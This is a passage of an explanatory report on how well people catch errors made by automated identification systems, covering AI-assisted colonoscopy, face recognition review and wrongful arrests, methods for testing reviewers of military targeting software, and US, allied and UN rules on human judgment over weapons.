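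An aid could also make people worse at the task when they later do it alone. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of this in medicine and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, who did not assign doctors at random. It concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

A study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

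The doctors may have come to depend on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and then have all the doctors work without it, but Sánchez's search found no such trial.

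The evidence is much better for performance with AI switched on. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of those examined with AI and 40.4 percent of those examined without it. If both findings are right, a hospital can detect more adenomas while the software works, but fewer than it did before adopting the software when it fails.

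## Human review of face recognition matches

Face recognition software scores how alike the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. In border control and police work, a person often reviews the match before anyone acts on it. In a 2026 study, 801 untrained people reviewed false matches made by commercial software. They accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches at the loosest threshold and 21 percent at the strictest. The published accounts of Maven, Patriot and Lavender contain no comparable figure for how often people accept the system's mistakes.

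### Strangers that software took for one person

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, began with good photographs of 2,087 people. Four commercial algorithms compared these in almost nine million pairs. For each algorithm, the researchers found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. These thresholds divide the false matches into three levels. A pair at the loosest level passes the one-in-1,000 threshold but fails the one-in-10,000 threshold.

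The researchers took each algorithm's three highest-scoring false matches from each level, which made the test about as hard as that level allowed. Each reviewer judged nine false matches and three true ones from a single algorithm, on a scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

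| Level (software's false match rate) | False matches accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Strictest (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The 10 percent follows from the d' and c in the same row. Reviewers recognised 67 percent of the true matches, but there were only six of these pairs. The researchers had picked them for their low scores, so reviewers would probably recognise a larger share in ordinary use.

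The faces becoming harder to tell apart can account for the whole fall in c, though Edakoth and colleagues interpret it as a weaker inclination to answer "different". Because c is measured from the midpoint between true and false pairs, which moves half as far as d' changes, a fall of 0.57 in d' lowers c by 0.28 even if the reviewers' cutoff stays where it was. The reviewers probably used the same cutoff throughout, since they saw the pairs in random order and did not know which level each came from.

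### Fewer errors, but harder ones

A stricter threshold removes the false matches that the software scores as least similar and leaves the closest lookalikes. People rely on some of the same features as the software, so the remaining pairs also look more alike to them. A review mentioned earlier found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate, but trust in the software cannot explain the drop here because these reviewers never saw its answer.

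Total errors still fall. Suppose the software compares ten million pairs of different people, and reviewers accept false matches at the rates in the table above.

| Threshold | False matches by the software | Accepted by reviewers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 880 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 115 | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 21 | 79% |

Making the software 100 times stricter therefore cuts the final errors about 42-fold. The calculation assumes that reviewers would also accept 21 percent of the ten false matches that pass the one-in-a-million threshold. The study did not test this assumption. If reviewers accepted all ten, the last total would be 29 instead of 21. In the paper's results, reviewers' detection rate fell from about 91 to 79 percent, while their acceptance rate more than doubled. The discussion section overstates the fall in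 detection, describing it as more than half.

In the table, tightening the threshold prevents more false matches than adding reviewers does. The software makes 100 false matches at the strict setting without review, compared with 880 that remain after people review its output at the loose setting. All four algorithms missed at most 1 percent of true matches at every threshold, so the strict setting loses few of them. With photographs this good, an agency should tighten the threshold first and then add reviewers to catch some of the remaining false matches.

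Even strict thresholds are inadequate for large databases. If police search a million photographs at the one-in-100,000 threshold, they can expect ten false matches, and untrained reviewers would accept about two of them. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, the only right answer is to reject every candidate. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on real searches than in the study, since a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

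### Algorithms whose mistakes are easier to see

The d' and c values for the four algorithms imply that, at the strictest level, reviewers accepted about 16 or 17 percent of the false matches from two algorithms, 24 percent from a third and 29 percent from the fourth. The algorithms had similar accuracy, so an agency could not have predicted this difference by comparing their benchmark scores.

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that algorithms differ in how far they use the same facial features as people. If an algorithm relies heavily on features that people also notice, its false matches will fool people too. If it relies on other features, it may match two faces that look obviously different to a person. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found evidence that the features used by people and algorithms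 partly overlap. They asked 111 people to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked and compared the ratings with an algorithm's scores. The correlation was 0.54 for pairs showing the same person and 0.43 for pairs showing different people, though there were only 16 pairs of the second kind.

The ranking of the four algorithms is less certain than the general point. Each algorithm contributed only three false matches at each level, so one pair of lookalikes could raise its acceptance rate considerably. Testing 801 people reduces the uncertainty about reviewers but not about pairs. An agency would need to test many more of an algorithm's errors before choosing it on these grounds.

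Reviewers may also miss easy-to-see errors once they know the software's verdict. In an experiment reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), the system made mistakes only on pairs of faces that more than 89 percent of people judge correctly. Participants who saw its verdicts still often failed to correct its mistakes.

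### When the reviewer sees the verdict

Conditions in the 2026 study favoured the reviewers. The reviewers had no time limit, the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, and the software's decision was not shown. Three quarters of the pairs were false, meaning they showed two different people, which may have made reviewers more likely to answer "different". False pairs are rare at a border, where nearly every traveller carries their own passport. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25 percent of false pairs when half of all pairs were false, but nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were.

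In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave volunteers 12 face pairs, either with no label or with a label of "same person" or "different people" that was right half the time. Volunteers accepted 19 percent of pairs of different people as matches without a label, 25 percent when told "same" and 17 percent when told "different". The labels changed how readily volunteers accepted a match (their criterion), but didn't clearly change how well they could tell true matches from false ones (d'). The effect was the same whether the researchers attributed the label to a computer or a person. If a "same" label had an equally strong effect on the strictest false matches of 2026, reviewers would accept about 27 percent of them instead of 21 percent.

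Telling people to disregard the verdict does not solve the problem. In an earlier experiment, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), participants told to ignore the labels on the screen still followed them.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people relied on the software more under time pressure. The 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they matched. They then saw the verdict of a simulated system, which they knew to be right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. Unlike the military experiments described earlier, this one varied the viewing time but kept the pairs equally difficult. Participants switched answers in 17.7 percent of trials after two seconds of viewing and 14.8 percent after ten.

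The system's verdicts raised participants' average accuracy from 65 to 79 percent. The system alone would have scored 92.3 percent, but participants rejected some correct verdicts and accepted some wrong ones. When the verdict was wrong, the number of correct answers fell by 31 percent in the ten-second condition and by about 45 percent in the other two. That difference between conditions could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time. The photographs disappeared before the verdict appeared, so participants could not look at them again, although a real reviewer usually can.

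People were most likely to defer when they were unsure. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to a wrong verdict in 33 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for those who had been certain. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when masks hid part of the faces. A strict system's errors could therefore be especially hard to catch, because they both look more convincing and make reviewers more likely to defer.

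One possible remedy is to show reviewers the software's similarity score instead of a "match" or "mismatch" verdict. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 160 pairs, a tenth of which showed different people, and an algorithm that got every pair right. Both displays improved people's sensitivity equally, but those who saw only verdicts became more inclined to say "match" and so made more errors on the pairs showing different people. Those who saw scores changed their minds less when a score was close to the threshold. Because the algorithm made no mistakes, the experiment could not test whether scores help people catch an algorithm's mistakes.

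### Passport staff and lists of lookalikes

Practice alone does not seem to make people good at this task. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff with real application photographs and the software the staff used at work to look for identity fraud. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. Staff had 18 seconds to decide whether any of them showed the applicant and, if so, which one. The applicant appeared in half the lists.

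| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than the review staff, but would never have caught a fraud. The review staff had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and those with longer service were no more accurate. Individual passport staff scored between 20 and 85 percent, so choosing reviewers by a test could help more than choosing them by seniority.

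Students averaged 45 percent on adult faces in a first experiment without a time limit, so the limit does not explain the low scores. The photographs of adults were taken almost ten years apart on average, which makes recognition harder. White and colleagues also blame the search, because software that can pick from a million faces finds more convincing lookalikes than a researcher choosing from a small collection. A stricter threshold had the same effect in the 2026 study.

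The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. They overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else. Only seven examiners took part, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability made them better. Passport officers also make mistakes when no software is involved. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else.

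### Arrests after a match

Police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury of Southampton over a crime in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, after officers reviewed a face recognition match. His solicitor writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that the officers apparently noticed only that he and the suspect both looked Asian, and missed clear differences between them. Police had his photograph, which was more than four years old, only because of a previous wrongful arrest. This is his own lawyer's account, but a reviewer could have checked the distance and the age of the photograph without judging the faces.

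A second person's opinion may add little if it rests on the same resemblance. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that software found a "93 percent match" between Robert Dillon and a man filmed in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, some 300 miles from where Dillon was arrested. Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* adds that a witness later picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, so a witness who remembered that man was likely to choose him too. Detectives could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

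Evidence other than the photographs can expose a false match. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over a crime in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Travel or phone records might have cleared her much sooner than another look at the photographs.

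The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* cites a list by the American Civil Liberties Union that had reached 14. Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches police ran, how many false matches those searches produced or how many of those matches officers rejected. Some wrongful arrests probably never became public, and cases where officers correctly rejected a false match are documented even less often.

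## How a confirmation step can be tested, and what military rules require

Like police forces, militaries have not published how many wrong identifications their reviewers reject. A military could measure this without waiting for a wrong strike by giving reviewers identifications it already knows to be right or wrong and counting how many of each they accept. The published American, British and NATO rules call for testing and some form of human judgment or involvement, but not for this count.

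### Building a test from the machine's own errors

Testers would start with sensor data from past missions and establish what each object was, using ground visits, later photographs or other sensors. They would then run the current software on the data and keep both its correct and incorrect reports. Invented errors are a poor substitute because they can be too easy to spot, such as a "tank" label on a bus, while the software's real errors tend to involve objects that look like tanks. In face recognition, people accepted false matches returned at the strictest threshold more than twice as often as those returned at the loosest.

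The test should have about the same proportion of wrong reports as the field, and reviewers should face the same deadlines and queue as they do there, at the same point in a long shift. A second group of reviewers should judge the same objects without seeing the machine's label. Suppose 2,000 reports include 100 wrong ones, and the two groups perform as follows.

| | With the machine's label | Without the label |
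|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports accepted | 35 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Right reports rejected | 95 of 1,900 | 285 of 1,900 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 84.8% |

The label greatly improves overall accuracy, but it also raises the number of false acceptances from 20 to 35. The accuracy figure hides this increase because correct reports are much more common than wrong ones. Testers therefore need to report false acceptance and wrongful rejection separately. The false acceptance rate alone would also be misleading, because a reviewer who rejected every report would have a rate of zero.

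The group without the label shows how many errors come from the images and how many from the label. Testing whether the whole system beats ordinary searching would require a third group that searches the original imagery without software. The Swedish breast-screening trial similarly compared two complete procedures.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports already test people this way during normal work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener reports or misses the weapon, the software reveals that it was fictitious and records any miss. Supervisors can then estimate how often each screener finds weapons, which they could not do from the few real ones that pass through.

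In targeting, the planted item would be a wrong report. If the reviewer approved it, the software would cancel the approval, notify the reviewer and record a false acceptance. But a fault could send a planted target on to a weapon. Replaying old missions on a copy of the system is safer, although reviewers who know that nothing is at stake may behave differently.

Planted items also need to be rare, because people miss rare things more often. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar gap among radiologists. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal work over several months, and the radiologists missed 30 percent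 of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a separate set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12 percent.

In target review, the rare item is the machine's mistake, so a test in which half the reports are wrong will probably make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. Neither experiment used target reports, so the effect could differ in size, but people checking face pairs also missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare. Improving the software may also cause reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors, because the remaining errors become rarer and harder to see.

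Most of this effect seems to come from a shift in the criterion, not from a loss of sensitivity. People who seldom see a weapon become less willing to report one. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, made people more willing to report targets once targets became rare again. Planted errors might therefore train reviewers as well as test them. That would help the unit, but a heavily tested group would no longer represent an untested one.

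### How many trials a claim needs

If a reviewer accepts a share p of wrong reports, the chance of no false acceptances in n independent trials with wrong reports is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/n when p is small. Thirty trials without a false acceptance therefore support only a claim that the rate is below about 10 percent. Supporting a claim that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a false acceptance.

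Only trials on wrong reports measure a reviewer's false acceptance rate. If a reviewer handles 300 reports without a mistake but only 15 of them are wrong, that rate could still be as high as 18 percent. The rocket test at Fort Liberty included no wrong reports.

Requiring a perfect score also fails many good reviewers. The table gives the number of trials needed to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent when the test allows a few mistakes. The last column gives the chance that reviewers with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would pass.

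| False acceptances allowed | Trials on wrong reports | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

A first test would hardly need this precision, because the rates measured in other fields are much higher. Untrained people accepted between 8.5 and 21 percent of false face matches. If reviewers accepted 20 of 100 wrong target reports, the true rate would probably lie between 13 and 29 percent, which is enough for a commander to conclude that the check is weak. Testers comparing two groups need about 140 trials on wrong reports in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one above, between 35 and 20 percent.

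The trials must also be reasonably independent. If thirty reviewers each judge the same ten errors, they produce 300 trials but test only ten different errors, and all thirty might miss an eleventh. The same reviewer's mistakes also tend to be correlated. If each reviewer judges ten errors and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and a perfect score supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent.

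Such a test would not take much work by military standards. If 95 percent of the software's reports are right, testers need 6,000 reports to include 300 wrong ones. The Army's goal is for a cell of 20 people to make 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds per person. At that pace, the cell would review the 6,000 reports in six hours. If 99 percent are right, testers need 30,000 reports, which would take the cell 30 hours. Establishing what 30,000 objects really were would probably take far longer than reviewing the reports.

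### Candidates reviewed for each target found

A confirmation step can also fail because the machine produces too many reports for people to check. In the 10,000-object example, reviewers had to examine 585 reports to find 90 targets, or 6.5 reports for each target. This ratio shows a commander the workload more directly than a ROC curve does.

*Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci, 2026) counted reviews this way for software that searches drone images for small landmines. The image covered seven mines and recorded 272 bands of light per pixel. The software compared each pixel's spectrum with a reference spectrum for a mine and proposed six locations at a time. After each confirmed mine, it used that mine's pixels to improve the reference. The table covers four methods, including the standard version of the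 spectral angle mapper. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random mine pixel scores higher than a random background pixel.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Reviews to find the first mine | Five mines | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive coherence estimator | 0.999 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Constrained energy minimization | 0.995 | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Matched filter | 0.995 | 16 | 27 | 38 |
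| Spectral angle mapper | 0.828 | 1 | 9 | 2,897 |

The second and third methods have the same area under the curve, but one needs 22 reviews and the other 38. The image has 5.9 million background pixels, so even a method that ranks 99.5 percent of them below a typical mine pixel still ranks tens of thousands above it. An average per mine can also mislead. The spectral angle mapper had found five mines after nine reviews, so an operator might reasonably have expected to find the last two soon, but finding all seven would have taken 48 hours at a minute per review.

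In this study, the "operator" was a program that had the correct answers, so it never accepted a wrong location. A real operator who accepted one would also damage the search, because the software would add the wrong spectrum to its reference and might then propose more objects like it. The study covers one image and seven mines, and its numbers will not apply to other scenes. Its method of counting would work equally well for vehicles if testers used real operators instead of the program.

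### The American directive

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those intended to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). A weapon that fires after a person confirms the software's identification would normally count as semi-autonomous.

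Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, points out that the directive leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. The directive also calls for "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" operational tests. Gallego (2026), a US senator writing to Defense Secretary Hegseth, describes its procedures as ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation.

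A tester could measure false acceptance in a realistic operational test, but the directive does not require this or limit the acceptable rate. A weapon could therefore meet the rule on human judgment by having an "approve" button on its screen, even if operators press it for most wrong reports.

The directive is also about weapons, but much of the identification now happens in software such as Maven, which passes targets to many different weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The Pentagon would then have to test the people who approve Maven's detections as part of that system.

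### Changes ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review every year after that. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version in mid-September, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

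The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, but it also requires rigorous testing and calls for standard test methods within 120 days. A false acceptance rate would fit naturally in those methods, though officials may classify some of them. The memorandum's definitions make it less likely that the rate will be included. They treat reliability and robustness as properties of the system and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct it, and no term covers how often the person correcting it is right.

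Gallego worried that a hurried update would shorten testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might provoke such an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by software recommendations, but none of his six questions was about how often operators accept wrong recommendations.

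The military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The chapter warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Where people only monitor the system, as in Patriot's automatic mode, they can approve a wrong target by doing nothing, so testers would have to count the wrong engagements that operators failed to stop in time.

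### Allies and the United Nations

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, require members to test AI for safety and robustness within a defined use and throughout its life. An Australian Army article in The Cove compares such wording among Australia's partners and offers draft procedures for individual units, because the formal doctrine process has not yet released any. Neither the British nor the NATO text calls for measuring a false acceptance rate. NATO's requirement comes closer, since a unit could define the use as "software plus reviewer" and test both.

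The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has held them since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its current task is to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. A 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but gave no way to measure either.

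Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, counts 130 governments that support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Hehir campaigns for such an agreement at the Future of Life Institute and wants it to require meaningful human control. A treaty with that requirement would still need a test for it, because governments might disagree about whether a reviewer with 20 seconds and no other evidence qualifies.

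### Who would run the tests

The Pentagon has fewer people to do this work than it had two years ago. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational test office, which independently oversees weapons testing, to cut its staff by about half, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also cut the civilian harm teams, which removed another kind of check. Those teams had no part in the Minab review. Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body for autonomous weapons, has any staff dedicated to civilian harm.

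The Pentagon's inspector general issued a review in May 2026, which Oliverio summarises, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) issued one in October. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

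Those principles come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO's review director said is different from a formal instruction. The office that teaches staff about them has filled three of its ten posts and is unlikely to fill the rest. The ten projects are among more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the GAO's counts can't be generalized to the whole Pentagon. The three officials' uncertainty about monitoring is still important for target recognition, because both the software's errors and the reviewers' habits can change when a unit moves to new terrain.

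Congress has taken up the subject but has not yet set a measure. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved new provisions, an early step towards a law. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre at its 16 September hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a bipartisan body of House members, holds hearings but does not write laws, and its witness list included nobody from the Pentagon. According to Oliverio, the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

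A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations. They were concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

### Whether anyone records that AI was used

Investigators would first have to identify such operations. The Pentagon may be unable to do that, as with the 2024 strike in al-Qaim. Neither the 2023 directive nor NSPM-11 requires commanders to mark a strike as AI-assisted.

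A yes-or-no mark would help little, because almost every American strike may soon pass through Maven's map at some stage. Investigators would need to know whether the software first detected the object, suggested its class or only displayed a record that a person had entered, as officials said happened with Minab. A useful record would include the software version, the label and score on the screen, the other evidence the reviewer opened, how long the reviewer took and what they decided. Memory would be a poor substitute, since the airline pilots remembered seeing signs that confirmed an engine fire when no such signs had appeared.

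Each rejected report and each later-discovered mistake in the same records could be used as a test case for the next group of reviewers. Testers would still need to add a random sample of other reports.

### "Humans make decisions"

The Pentagon answers its critics by saying that people remain in charge. Lyngaas quotes Hegseth telling a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, and another told CNN that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. These claims are about authority, and nothing in the public evidence on Iran, where people approved the strike on the school, contradicts them.

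Critics mostly question whether that authority has any effect. Hehir argues that operators trust software too much and face more targets than they can verify. She cites American and Israeli claims of 4,000 targets hit in the first four days of the war with Iran. The experiments on automation bias and time pressure support her concern, but the number of targets alone does not prove that reviews were poor. A large enough staff could have checked them all, or might have checked fixed targets months earlier.

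Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of the school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. For target recognition, a commander could answer that question far better with measured error rates for the software and its reviewers. General Michael Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, has described a system built to handle more than 1,000 targets a day. If a person reviews each of 1,000 daily reports, 5 percent of the reports are wrong, and reviewers accept 20 percent of the wrong ones, ten wrong targets get through every day. If reviewers accept only 1 percent of the wrong ones, one gets through every two days.
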